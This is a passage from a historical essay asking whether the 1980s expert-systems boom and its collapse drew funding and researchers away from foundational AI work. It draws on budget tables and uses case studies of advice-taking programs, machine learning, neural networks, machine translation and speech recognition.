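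A more serious concern is that the critics had a stake in research funding. McCarthy was drafting an appeal for it. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that enthusiasm and fear of foreign competition were drawing scarce people and money towards risky, short-term development. But it based much of its account on a workshop with AI researchers, so its warning is not independent evidence, and budget records are a better test of the critics' claims.

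### What happened to the research budget

On the panel with Schank, DARPA's Ron Ohlander said that the agency's basic AI programme was continuing at the same level. A month later, McCarthy reported that Congress had eliminated it. The National Research Council gives figures for these years in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The applied figures include Strategic Computing.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
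|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic AI research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| All federal agencies, basic | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| All federal agencies, applied | 61.5 | 94 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188 |
| Basic share of the total | 42% | 40% | 32% | 33% | 31% |

McCarthy's figure of $21 million closely matches DARPA's entire budget for basic AI research in 1984, so he was probably describing a real threat. But the 1985 figures show no such cut, and DARPA's basic spending rose by more than half that year. Congress had not yet passed the 1985 defence budget when McCarthy wrote his draft. Most likely, legislators proposed the cut and later dropped it, or DARPA found the money under another heading. Ohlander's account was closer to what happened, though it was still too cautious.

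Over the four years, federal spending on basic AI research nearly doubled, but applied spending tripled, so the basic share fell from 42% to 31%. As in the invented field, the share fell while the total rose, though these figures are for dollars, not people. Anyone who looked at the new contracts in 1988 would have thought basic research was losing ground, even though its funding had grown substantially.

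The division between basic and applied research is partly a matter of labels. The government classified all of Strategic Computing as applied, although in its 1986 budget DARPA assigned only $27 million of the programme's $150 million directly to military applications. Much of the rest was for underlying technology, including chips, computer designs and AI. But the basic share fell however one treats the programme. It fell from 88% to 73% if all of Strategic Computing counts as basic research, and from 78% to 54% if the programme is left out.

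It is harder to say what would have happened without the boom. Basic spending might have stayed near its 1984 level without commercial expert systems or fear of the Japanese project. DARPA's basic AI budget had been fairly stable for several years before then, at $15 million to $20 million by Ohlander's estimate. If spending would have stayed near that level, the boom increased the money available for foundational research, and McCarthy and Schank were wrong about its effect on funding, though they could still have been right about its effect on researchers.

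### Too few researchers

American universities were short of computer scientists before the expert-systems boom began. Around 1980, they awarded only about 250 doctorates in the subject a year, according to the Computing Research Association. Fewer than half of the recipients took faculty posts, and many graduate students left for industry without finishing. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science had risen from 2,388 to 15,121 in ten years. A 1983 study found that computer science had twice as many bachelor's graduates per faculty member as electrical engineering.

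The shortage of programmers predated the expert-systems boom, so the boom can't have caused it. Companies of all kinds already wanted programmers, and students wanted to become programmers. The boom added new demand for a small group within the profession.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the top universities had only about 60 faculty members in expert systems, language understanding and vision, the three parts of AI with the most obvious commercial and military uses. They produced about 30 doctorates a year, and half of those graduates went into industry. AI professors supervised an average of about ten graduate students each, compared with four or fewer in other fields. They also had to find time for teaching, grant proposals, consulting and, in some cases, their own companies. MIT prohibited professors from supervising students who worked for companies in which the professors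 had a substantial interest.

If every graduate who did not go into industry had become a professor at one of these universities, and no professor had left, the faculty would have grown by 15 a year, from 60 to 90 in two years. That is a 50% increase, while federal spending on basic AI research rose by 85% between 1984 and 1986. Even on these generous assumptions, money grew much faster than the number of people trained to use it. Some of the extra money could pay for better computers or more students, which may have made each professor more productive. Some probably went into higher salaries, as Goolsbee found when government research spending rose in other fields.

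DARPA expected the shortage of AI specialists to get worse. At a workshop in October 1983, Ohlander said that industry would need more of them as it expanded to do military work. Students supported by Strategic Computing would eventually ease the shortage, but the existing professors had to train them first.

Universities, companies and the NSF responded to the wider shortage in computer science by buying equipment, supporting doctoral students and creating faculty posts. Several companies funded only students who committed to academic careers, and companies cooperated to limit how many professors and graduate students they hired away. This restraint means that they had come to see the loss of teachers as a threat to their own supply of staff. By 1990, the annual number of doctorates had risen to about 1,000.

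This help came late for AI. A student who began a doctorate in 1984 and took the five or six years that Schank mentioned would have finished around 1990, when the boom was over. The premise that researchers were scarce therefore holds up well for the boom. There is much less evidence on whether researchers worked less on foundational problems as a result. Nobody seems to have followed the AI researchers of 1980 through the decade and recorded what each worked on. The budget figures and the shortage suggest that foundational work grew more slowly than the money for it, which could be true whether the boom helped or hurt that work.

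### The collapse

Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the 1984 panel, opened it by describing a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, the Japanese gave up, every start-up went under, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said that some people called this an "AI winter" and that he did not think it very likely.

The panelists disagreed about how disappointment might spread. Schank expected large companies to set up AI groups with hardly any trained staff. When those groups failed to produce results, he thought, the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Pentagon, and research would lose its support. John McDermott thought customers who had expected too much would simply become better informed. Ohlander expected some companies to fail but thought the government would keep up its funding.

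The industry began to collapse in the late 1980s. Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines. Customers found that they had to hire specialists to maintain software meant to replace experts, and a shortage of those specialists had driven up their wages. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its driverless vehicle. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved machine intelligence, although it had some remarkable technical successes. The program's managers dropped its weak parts and continued the strong ones under the name of high-performance computing.

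DARPA's basic AI research suffered along with the products. The agency cut its spending on basic AI research from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, while its applied AI spending rose by more than $15 million. Civilian agencies made up the difference that year, so total federal spending on basic AI research hardly changed. A steeper decline followed between 1991 and 1996, when DARPA's information-sciences budget, which contained its basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year. The 1996 figure was about what the agency had spent on basic AI research in 1984, without adjusting for inflation.

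*Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* warned that defence cuts had reduced total AI research and shifted what remained away from basic science and long-term projects. It found that only one AI vendor had sales above $40 million in 1993, and predicted that companies would not come close to making up the loss.

This harm is separate from the one Schank described. A researcher who ignored expert systems and kept working on a hard problem could at least expect more grant money to be available during the boom, but could lose a grant in the bust because other people's products had disappointed customers. A boom could therefore damage foundational research after it ended, even if it did no harm while it lasted.

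It is hard to tell how much of the damage the bust caused, because the Cold War had ended and the Pentagon was cutting its budget for reasons unrelated to expert systems. Universities also kept some of what AI had gained. In 1968, the model curriculum of the main American computing society included one advanced elective on AI. By 1991, AI and robotics was one of ten subject areas that every computer science student was supposed to study, though for only nine hours of lectures. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American companies and the Pentagon were losing interest.

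## Did the boom stall machine learning and advice taking?

In the 1980s, two open problems underlay the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, machine learning and *advice taking*. Advice taking means building a program that accepts general advice in a person's own terms and turns it into behaviour without being reprogrammed. Both problems count as foundational because companies could sell expert systems without solving either. They can be followed from the years before the boom to its end, even without records of what individual researchers worked on.

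### Programs that take advice

John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker" in a 1958 talk, which he published as *Programs with Common Sense* (1960). In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has a list of facts, written as sentences of logic: the man is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. It also has general rules, such as that he can walk anywhere within his home and drive anywhere within the county. From these it deduces that he can walk to the car and then drive to the airport, and it concludes with an instruction to walk to the car.

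A user could change what such a program does without rewriting it, for example by telling it that a bus also goes to the airport.

In the discussion after the talk, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that a taxi might be cheaper and that the man could cancel his flight. The difficulty comes from ordinary logic, in which a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. If someone told the program that the car had a flat tyre, it would still conclude that the man could drive. By 1980, McCarthy had developed a method called circumscription, which lets a program assume that nothing unusual is wrong unless it has information to the contrary.

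Few people tried to build an advice taker in the meantime. One was Barbara Huberman at Stanford, whose *The Advice Taker and GPS* (1965) discussed solving McCarthy's kind of problem with the methods of the General Problem Solver, an earlier program. The lull began long before companies were selling expert systems and lasted until the late 1970s. One university lecturer later credited expert systems with a major part in ending it.

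The most ambitious program of the revival was Jack Mostow's FOO, short for "First Operational Operationaliser". It grew out of a two-year project at RAND, an American research institute, on transferring expertise from people to machines. *Knowledge Acquisition, Knowledge Programming, and Knowledge Refinement* (Hayes-Roth, 1980) describes the project. FOO took advice about the card game Hearts. In each round, called a trick, players take turns putting down one card, following the suit of the first card if possible, and whoever plays the highest card of that suit takes all the cards played. Some cards carry penalty points, so players usually try not to take them.

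A beginner understands the advice "avoid taking points" at once. A program can't act on it directly, because the only thing a player can do is choose a card. *Example Learning System*, a set of lecture notes from Cardiff University, gives the main steps by which FOO turned the advice into a choice of card:

1. A person writes the advice in FOO's notation, as an instruction to avoid taking points during a trick.
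2. FOO replaces "avoid" and "trick" with their definitions. The player must now not take points while everyone puts down a card and the winner takes the cards.
3. FOO looks for the part of the trick in which the player could take points. Putting down a card can't do it, which leaves the moment when the winner takes the cards.
4. FOO compares "the winner takes a card" with "the player takes a point card". These can be the same event if the player is the winner, so the goal becomes not to win a trick that contains points.
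5. The player doesn't yet know who will win. After several more steps, FOO arrives at a rule that the player can follow: when following suit in a trick that may contain points, play a low card.

The result is only a rule of thumb, since a low card wins if the others are even lower. FOO also needed a person to guide its choice of steps. Mostow's next program, BAR, planned more of the steps itself, but a person still had to choose among its plans, according to *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (1983).

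Another problem was what to do when two pieces of advice recommended different cards. In 1979, Mostow and Hayes-Roth's *Operationalizing Heuristics* listed combining advice among the tasks of such a system. But in 2000, Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues wrote in *Learning to Use Operational Advice* that they knew of no program that had ever played Hearts with FOO's advice. They built several players from the procedures that Mostow had derived from 11 pieces of advice. One counted how many relevant pieces of advice recommended each card, and played a card with the highest count. Others learned from practice games how much weight to give each piece of advice in different situations.

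In three tournaments of 100,000 games, the players that had learned took an average of about 3.6 penalty points a game. The voting player took 4.3, and a player that chose its cards at random took 7.0, so FOO's advice was useful even without learning. A programmer could have written the voting player in 1981, but apparently nobody did for almost twenty years, which suggests that researchers had neglected this line of work.

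Some of the few people involved had moved to other work. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the RAND project, helped found Teknowledge, one of Feigenbaum's expert-system companies, in 1981. By 1985, Mostow had turned to studying how engineers design things. Hayes-Roth's move is just what Schank complained about, but one case can't show how common such moves were.

Companies preferred a more practical approach, which Randall Davis had developed in the 1970s with a program called TEIRESIAS. It worked with Mycin, the medical expert system. When Mycin gave a wrong answer, TEIRESIAS took the doctor back through the rules that had produced it until the doctor found a wrong rule or noticed that one was missing. The doctor then typed a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS translated it and compared it with similar rules, in case the doctor had forgotten a condition. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*,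 Davis contrasted this dialogue with programs that work out rules from data on their own.

TEIRESIAS needed much more specific advice than FOO. A doctor could tell it what to conclude from certain test results, but somebody would first have had to turn a general warning against unnecessary drugs into rules.

Most later tools resembled TEIRESIAS. *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, by Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins, reviewed the 31 papers on learning at the main international AI conference in 1985. Only five concerned programs that acquire knowledge by working with people, and none of those programs took general advice as FOO had. One of the five papers described SALT, which XCON's designer, John McDermott, had worked on. SALT used menus to ask an expert how to choose each component of a product, what limits the design had to satisfy, and how to change a design that broke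 one of them. It then wrote the rules for the expert system.

Another of the five came from work on an expert system at Schlumberger, the oil-services company. Davis's TEIRESIAS had relied on the expert to find the faulty rule. The new program searched for it using a record of why each rule was in the system. It excluded rules that were true by definition and considered those with theoretical support only as a last resort. It then opened an editor so the expert could correct the rule. In this case, a company's product gave researchers a setting in which to improve on Davis's work.

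Bruce Buchanan, who had helped create Dendral and Mycin, suggested in *Can Machine Learning Offer Anything to Expert Systems?* (1989) that editors such as SALT met McCarthy's 1958 challenge. His claim seems too generous, because SALT could accept only knowledge that fitted the categories its designers had prepared for configuring products, whereas McCarthy wanted to be able to tell a program about anything. In his private notes *An advice giver and advice taker* (1982), for example, he recalled forgetting his badge for the Livermore laboratory and sketched a program that would remind him what to check when he told it his plans.

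Research on advice taking continued. *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, by Laird, Yager and colleagues, described a program around 1990 that learned to move blocks with a robot arm by taking advice from a person, and there were other projects during the 1990s. But the boom probably shifted work from programs that interpret general advice to tools that help experts write rules. It is less clear that the field would have made more progress on advice taking without the boom. It had produced little on the problem in the twenty years before FOO, and FOO existed partly because of interest in expert systems. So few researchers were involved that the work could also have faded because one or two of them wanted to do something else.

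### Learning from examples

Machine learning grew quickly during the same years. In *Learning* (1983), Scott wrote that it had undergone "something of a renaissance". He argued that AI researchers had until recently been much more interested in how a program performs than in how it acquires the knowledge to do so.

There was a reasonable argument for ignoring learning. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, asked why anyone would make a machine learn what a programmer could simply put in, since people learn slowly and a computer can copy another computer's knowledge in moments. Scott answered that putting knowledge into expert systems had turned out to be very laborious, and that experts often couldn't explain how they made their decisions. A machine might learn as slowly as a person, but it would only have to learn once, because everyone else could copy the result.

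Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell (1983), in *Machine Learning*, also wrote that many people had recently turned to the subject as a way past the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Researchers who want grants have an incentive to connect their work to a problem companies care about, and Buchanan openly described expert systems as a strong rationale for funding research on learning. Even if some of this was salesmanship, any grants it won would still have paid for research on learning.

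Donald Michie ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh, where he and his colleagues tested how well experts could describe their own skills. They found that the more complex the skill, the less of it the experts could put into words. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) noted that experts teach human apprentices mostly by showing them well-chosen examples, and proposed that they teach machines the same way.

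Researchers at the University of Illinois had already tried this with soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made a diagnosis. A learning program produced a second set from several hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Michalski, Davis and colleagues compared the two sets on 340 cases in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. The system could offer several possible diagnoses, ranked by how well they fitted the plant.

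| | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

The experts' rules usually listed the right disease but often did not rank it first. Their first diagnosis was wrong in about 96 cases, compared with eight for the learned rules.

Michie reported figures from an earlier version of the study, which Richard Chilausky, Barry Jacobsen and Ryszard Michalski had published in 1976. Jacobsen was a specialist in soybean diseases, and his rules were right in 83% of cases. When he saw that the learned rules had misclassified only one plant out of 376, he worked hard to improve his own rules and raised their accuracy to 93%. He then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his reference.

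These results exaggerate how much a program could learn from examples alone. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, pointed out that the Illinois program had used some of the experts' knowledge as well as the cases. They also knew of nobody who had repeated the comparison on a different problem. In their own small test, 14 students graded imaginary lecturers and then wrote down the rules they thought they had followed. Three learning methods were given some of the grades, and all three predicted the other grades better than the students' rules did. But the students were not experts and wrote their rules in one attempt, whereas knowledge engineers would have spent months improving them.

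ID3 was the most commercially successful learning program. Its basic method came from work in the 1960s by the psychologist Earl Hunt, which AI researchers had overlooked. Ross Quinlan had been Hunt's assistant as a doctoral student. In 1978, while visiting Stanford, Quinlan developed ID3 from Hunt's method to solve an exercise that Michie had set for a class there.

ID3 produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, described how it works. It starts with the question that most reduces its uncertainty about the answer. If a fraction *p* of the examples are diseased plants and the rest are healthy, the uncertainty in bits is:

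H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose there are eight plants and four are diseased, so H = 1. A question about leaf spots divides them into two groups of four, with three diseased plants in one group and one in the other. The uncertainty in each group is 0.81 bits, so the question removes 0.19 bits. A question about seed colour separates the diseased plants from the healthy ones and removes the whole bit, so ID3 uses that question first. If any group is still mixed, ID3 selects another question for that group in the same way.

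With a large collection of examples, ID3 builds a decision tree from a small sample and tests it on the rest. It then adds some of the misclassified examples to the sample and builds a new tree from scratch. Quinlan used this method on a chess problem in which a player with a rook must see how to win the opponent's knight. He spent months writing the best program he could by hand. ID3 built an equally accurate program in 34 seconds, and that program ran five times faster than his. But Quinlan first had to work out which 49 features of a position it should use.

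Michie's laboratory extended ID3 and turned it into Expert-Ease, a product for the IBM personal computer. A later product, RuleMaster, helped build a system that diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers from gases dissolved in their cooling fluid. An insurance company used the system, which agreed with the human expert in all 30 test cases. Michie had an interest in promoting these products, but he was frank about one of their weaknesses. A chess master who looked at Quinlan's tree could make no sense of it, and Michie thought it would be dangerous to control a nuclear power station with a program that was so hard to understand.

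Research on learning grew along with the commercial products. The first workshop on machine learning was held at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, and three more followed by 1987. The 1985 conference that Dietterich and his colleagues reviewed had 31 papers on learning, more than any earlier conference in the series. Researchers had submitted 75, which made learning the fourth most popular subject, after expert systems, natural language and knowledge representation. Dietterich and his colleagues also noticed a good supply of competent newcomers. The journal *Machine Learning* began in 1986, and the online index ML Anthology lists 22 papers for 1989.

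These figures show that the number did not fall. They are weaker evidence about the share of AI research that went to learning, since the whole field was growing too.

A critic could reply that only the kind of learning that supplied rules for expert systems did well, and there is some support for this. Quinlan's *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (1987) showed how to turn a decision tree into a small set of rules in the form that expert systems used. The work had a practical purpose, but the rules also usually classified new cases more accurately than the tree they came from.

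Other popular topics had no commercial use. In 1989, Buchanan observed that *explanation-based learning* was getting even more attention than learning from many examples. A program of this kind studies a single example, uses a theory of the subject to explain why the example belongs to a category, and generalises from the explanation. The method used Mostow's idea that knowledge has to be put into a form a program can use. Buchanan knew of no expert system built with the method.

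The 1985 conference also included foundational work by Leslie Valiant on which concepts a program can learn from examples in a reasonable amount of time. In his theory, a program can learn an inexact definition of a concept, provided the probability that it makes a mistake is below a chosen limit. The time it needs must not grow too quickly as the limit becomes stricter or the descriptions become longer. The theory covers learning programs in general, and companies didn't need it to sell expert systems.

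Companies had little to do with much of this research. Buchanan wrote that the commercial world "seems unconvinced that machine learning has anything to offer yet", and knowledge engineers still did most of the work by hand. He thought researchers were spending too much time on subjects where nobody needed a machine to learn and on methods with "crippling assumptions", such as error-free data. This is almost the opposite of Schank's complaint. Buchanan supported basic research, but he wanted more people to work on real applications, partly because he expected those applications to reveal new research problems.

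Overall, the boom seems to have helped this line of research, although the Illinois group and Quinlan had begun before there was much of a market. Expert systems gave researchers a good reason to study learning and an argument for funding it, and by the middle of the boom both practical and theoretical work on it was growing.

### Neural networks

The best argument for a stall concerns neural networks, which hardly featured in mainstream AI during the early 1980s. These networks learn by adjusting numerical weights on the connections between simple units. *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that they had vanished from AI textbooks by the time AI became a regular part of computer science courses in the 1980s.

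The trouble had started much earlier. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple images with a single layer of adjustable weights. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved how little such a layer could do. For example, a unit in such a layer cannot switch on when exactly one of two features is present and stay off otherwise. The unit switches on if the weights of the features that are present add up to more than a threshold *t*. For either feature to be enough by itself, both weights must be greater than *t*. For the unit to stay off when neither is present, *t* must be at least zero. But then the two weights together also add up to more than *t*, so the unit switches on when both features are present.

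Adding more layers removes this limit, but researchers had no widely accepted method for adjusting all the weights. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and by the mid-1970s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had persuaded most of the field to think of intelligence as the manipulation of symbols. This all happened before the expert-systems boom, and the criticism of perceptrons explains the decline much better than the boom does.

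The boom could still have prolonged it. Michie defined an expert system as one that can explain its advice, so a customer who wanted one would have had little use for a network whose knowledge was a long list of weights. Buchanan made this objection in 1989. He acknowledged that networks had some success at tasks such as reading characters, but attributed their popularity to the appeal of "getting something for nothing". He was a leading figure in expert systems, and views like his may have discouraged some students from working on networks.

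Neural network research revived during the boom. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in 1986, the year in which attendance at AI conferences peaked. Backpropagation measures the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. This solved the problem that had held back networks with several layers. Buchanan called neural networks popular only three years later.

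The revival took place mostly outside the leading AI laboratories. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and many other neural-network researchers came from engineering or physics. Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon but soon left for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. The United States may therefore have lost a leading researcher because of military money, but he kept working on the same problem in Canada.

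Bell Labs began using neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, with examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial machines were using them to read bank cheques. This was a narrow task with plenty of data. Most other tasks needed more data and much more powerful computers, and neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, some twenty years after expert systems had gone out of fashion. A lack of interest during the boom can explain only a small part of that delay.

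The history of neural networks better supports the kind of complaint Llion Jones made about today's AI, that a boom narrows the range of ideas. According to Communications of the ACM, AI became more pluralistic after the bust, when people lost faith in the dominant methods and made room for others. Neural networks had survived until then largely because psychologists, engineers and physicists could work on them without the AI establishment's approval.

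## Machine translation and speech recognition: two other waves of application

Unlike expert systems, which had paying customers from early on, machine translation had almost none when American government agencies began to fund it in the 1950s. Speech recognition depended for years on the Pentagon and a few large companies. The pressure on researchers in both fields to produce working systems came mostly from funders rather than from start-ups offering high salaries. A government committee helped end most American work on machine translation, while speech recognition eventually became a widely used product.

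### Machine translation before 1966

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into readable English, such as "TNT is produced from coal". The program could handle only a small set of sentences its designers had chosen, but the demonstration led to large-scale official support in the United States and the Soviet Union (Hutchins, 1990, *Out of the Shadows*).

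Ten years later, the American sponsors set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess what their funding had produced. According to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the Defense Department had spent $11.9 million, the NSF $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million, a total of $19.8 million. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) estimates that American spending on translation research was closer to $12 million to $13 million. Much of the Air Force's money probably went to computer equipment, and about $1.4 million supported the linguist Zellig Harris, whose work had little to do with translation.

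Some machine translation groups wanted a crude system that people could use at once, while others did fundamental research in the hope of good translations later. The NSF gave more than $900,000 to a group at MIT under Victor Yngve. He concluded that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it well, which he thought required basic knowledge that nobody yet had. So some of the money for machine translation went directly to foundational work.

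ALPAC treated translation mainly as a service the government was buying. The Air Force's machine translations, which people then corrected, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Outside contractors charged $33, and a government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for work that was better and arrived sooner. The committee also cited a study that tested how well people could read the Air Force's translations. The table compares those translations with ordinary human translations of the same documents.

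| | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Some programs printed several possible words and left the reader to choose, as in "safe/not dangerous/secure" in a description of space flights. There was also no shortage of human translators. The government's translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

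The committee was harsh in some respects. It compared general systems, some still experimental, with the hand-picked sentences of 1954, and it considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies. Hutchins (2014) notes that many people who received the early translations were satisfied because they wanted information quickly and could tolerate bad English.

ALPAC recommended that the government support linguistics "as science", without judging it by any foreseeable benefit to translation. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, added an estimate that four or five centres would need a total of $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the roughly $2 million a year that the agencies had been spending on machine translation. The Academy's reviewers had asked him for the estimate because they feared that the report alone would end support for computational linguistics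 too.

### The push or the cut?

The push for working systems probably helped the study of language. Lehmann (1989) wrote that the promise of translation had brought in money for studying language with computers, and that Georgetown had also trained specialists. According to ALPAC, most linguists in the mid-1950s believed that syntax was a matter of word order, word endings and the like, and that most ordinary sentences had only one possible structure. When researchers programmed grammars based on the first belief, computers found several structures for ordinary sentences, so the two beliefs could not both be true.

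The sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", credited to committee member Anthony Oettinger, illustrate the problem. A program that has only a list of which words can be nouns or verbs cannot determine that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, because that depends on the fact that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

Scholars disagree about how much this mattered to linguistics. ALPAC said the revolution in linguistics would have been much smaller without machine translation, but Hutchins thinks few would accept that view today. Sparck Jones (1997), in *How much has information technology contributed to linguistics?*, found that the work had mainly been research within the new field of computational linguistics.

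The cut did more damage, ending substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Hutchins recalls that interest in the subject became almost shameful. The cut was less sudden than is often assumed. Georgetown had received no money after 1963 and Harvard's project ended in 1964, while a project at the University of Texas survived until 1975. The report's case for basic research had much less effect than its conclusions about translation.

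The push for translation also made the funding cut more likely. ALPAC began by saying that the government could support this research because it was intellectually challenging and relevant or because it would soon save money. Since the agencies had mostly paid for practical results, the committee judged the work by that standard. Linguists who had accepted money for translation were therefore vulnerable when translation failed, much as basic AI researchers were when expert systems disappointed their customers. Without the promise of translation, however, the linguists might never have received the money.

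### Speech recognition and the shared tests

Pierce was just as sceptical about speech recognition. He discouraged funders with a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, in which he wrote that systems could get 95% of their input right under favourable conditions, but that performance fell drastically when conditions changed.

DARPA went ahead anyway in 1971, with a five-year programme costing $3 million a year. The head of its computing office wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people, according to the National Research Council.

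Most of the researchers tried to give their programs what a human listener knows, such as the rules of English, who is speaking and what that person might want to say. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, relied on statistics instead. A recogniser of their kind chooses the words that maximise the product of two probabilities:

P(words) × P(sound | words)

The first is the probability that somebody would say those words, and the second is the probability that those words would produce the recorded sound. Suppose the recogniser has just identified "polar", and the next word sounds like "beer" or "bear". The sound fits "beer" a little better, with a probability of 0.03 against 0.02. But "bear" follows "polar" 30% of the time in the recogniser's text collection, and "beer" only 0.01% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.006 for "bear" and 0.000003 for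 "beer", so the recogniser chooses "bear". This calculation uses counts of word pairs and doesn't require any knowledge of what the words mean. A *hidden Markov model* extends it to a whole sentence by finding the most probable sequence of hidden words behind the sounds.

The Bakers' method soon did better than its competitors. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, which followed their program, came closest to DARPA's target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance. Some of DARPA's managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years.

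At IBM, a group led by Fred Jelinek kept going. It estimated its probabilities partly from 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had typed into computers while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984, the group's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence, according to Communications of the ACM. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The Bakers had also worked at IBM, but they left in 1979 because they wanted to sell simpler systems sooner, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982.

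DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, and this time it agreed on the tests with the researchers. Each year, the groups ran their systems on the same carefully designed material. Companies and universities from several countries joined in, and everyone quickly adopted whatever worked best. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) judged that Jelinek's most important contribution was promoting this kind of competition as a way of doing research.

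Critics thought that the tests narrowed the range of methods and reduced the emphasis on basic research. Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict this, since a shared score rewards only one kind of progress. The scores could also make the systems look better than they were. In 1993, recognisers still made many more errors in everyday conditions than in the laboratory, a problem Pierce had complained about long before. Yet the methods led to products. In 1997, Dragon released a dictation program for ordinary computers that had a vocabulary of 23,000 words and did not require pauses between words.

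### The low-hanging fruit

IBM extended its statistical methods to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 they had entered the mainstream of language research. Kenneth Church helped bring this about. The field's main conference had very few statistical papers in 1990, but a decade later nearly all of its papers were statistical.

Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, looked back on this success with some regret. He and his colleagues had wanted only "a seat at the table", but they left little room for anyone else. The field had been struggling with very hard problems, and they proposed to "pick some low hanging fruit" instead, such as labelling each word in a text as a noun, verb or other part of speech. He expected the next generation to find most of the easy gains gone and to need linguistics that nobody was teaching them.

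His main example was the link between words that are far apart. The statistical systems of the 1990s often used *trigrams*, or three-word sequences, to predict each word from the two before it. In "The students who missed the last train were late", a trigram model predicts the verb from "last train" alone, so it will probably rate "was" as more likely than "were". The word that determines the verb's form, "students", is too far back. Looking further back soon becomes impractical. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possible trigrams, and each extra word multiplies the number by 10,000, so most sequences never appear in any collection of text.

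Other problems on Church's list were of different kinds:

- **Clauses inside clauses.** A sentence can contain a clause that contains another clause, and so on. Noam Chomsky proved in the 1950s that no method with a fixed amount of memory can handle unlimited nesting.
- **Words whose force depends on their target.** AT&T had a collection of comments written by its telephone operators. An insulting term counted as good news if it described a competitor and as bad news if it described AT&T. A system that adds up a score for each word can't represent this, for the same reason that a single-layer Perceptron can't detect exactly one of two features.
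- **Stress.** Speakers stress different syllables in "politics" and "political", which changes the sound of the "l" and the "t". Speech recognisers made little use of this.

Church's account supports the complaint that applied work can crowd out hard problems. But he says the turn to easy problems succeeded because funding was severely short after the expert-systems boom and researchers wanted results they could count on. A bust can therefore push a field towards applied work at least as strongly as a boom.

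### What happened to the hard problems

Church suggested in 2011 that the field might soon return to explicit theories of language. He expected machine translation to use richer linguistic representations and speech recognition to need information about stress. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) acknowledged that the field had unexpectedly turned to neural networks instead, and that nearly all the papers at the leading conferences used machine learning.

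These networks dealt with much of the list without anyone solving the problems in the way Church had in mind. In a transformer, the calculation for each word can draw on words much earlier in the passage, so "students" can affect the choice of "were". Extra layers remove the limit that made insulting terms hard to score. A speech recogniser trained directly on recordings can learn the effects of stress without programmed rules, if those effects help it recognise words. Chomsky's proof still holds for any network with a fixed memory, but people rarely nest clauses more than two or three deep, so the proof has little bearing on whether a system is useful.

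Church's history supports the third premise, that foundational problems get less work, if the premise is about their share of research. Within ten years, statistical papers displaced almost everything else at one conference. The history is weaker evidence that researchers would have made more progress on these problems without the boom. Linguists elsewhere continued to study syntax and stress, and Church wrote that attempts to handle unusual long-distance links had tended to break more sentences than they fixed. More people working on those links in the 1990s might have achieved little with the computers and data of the time.

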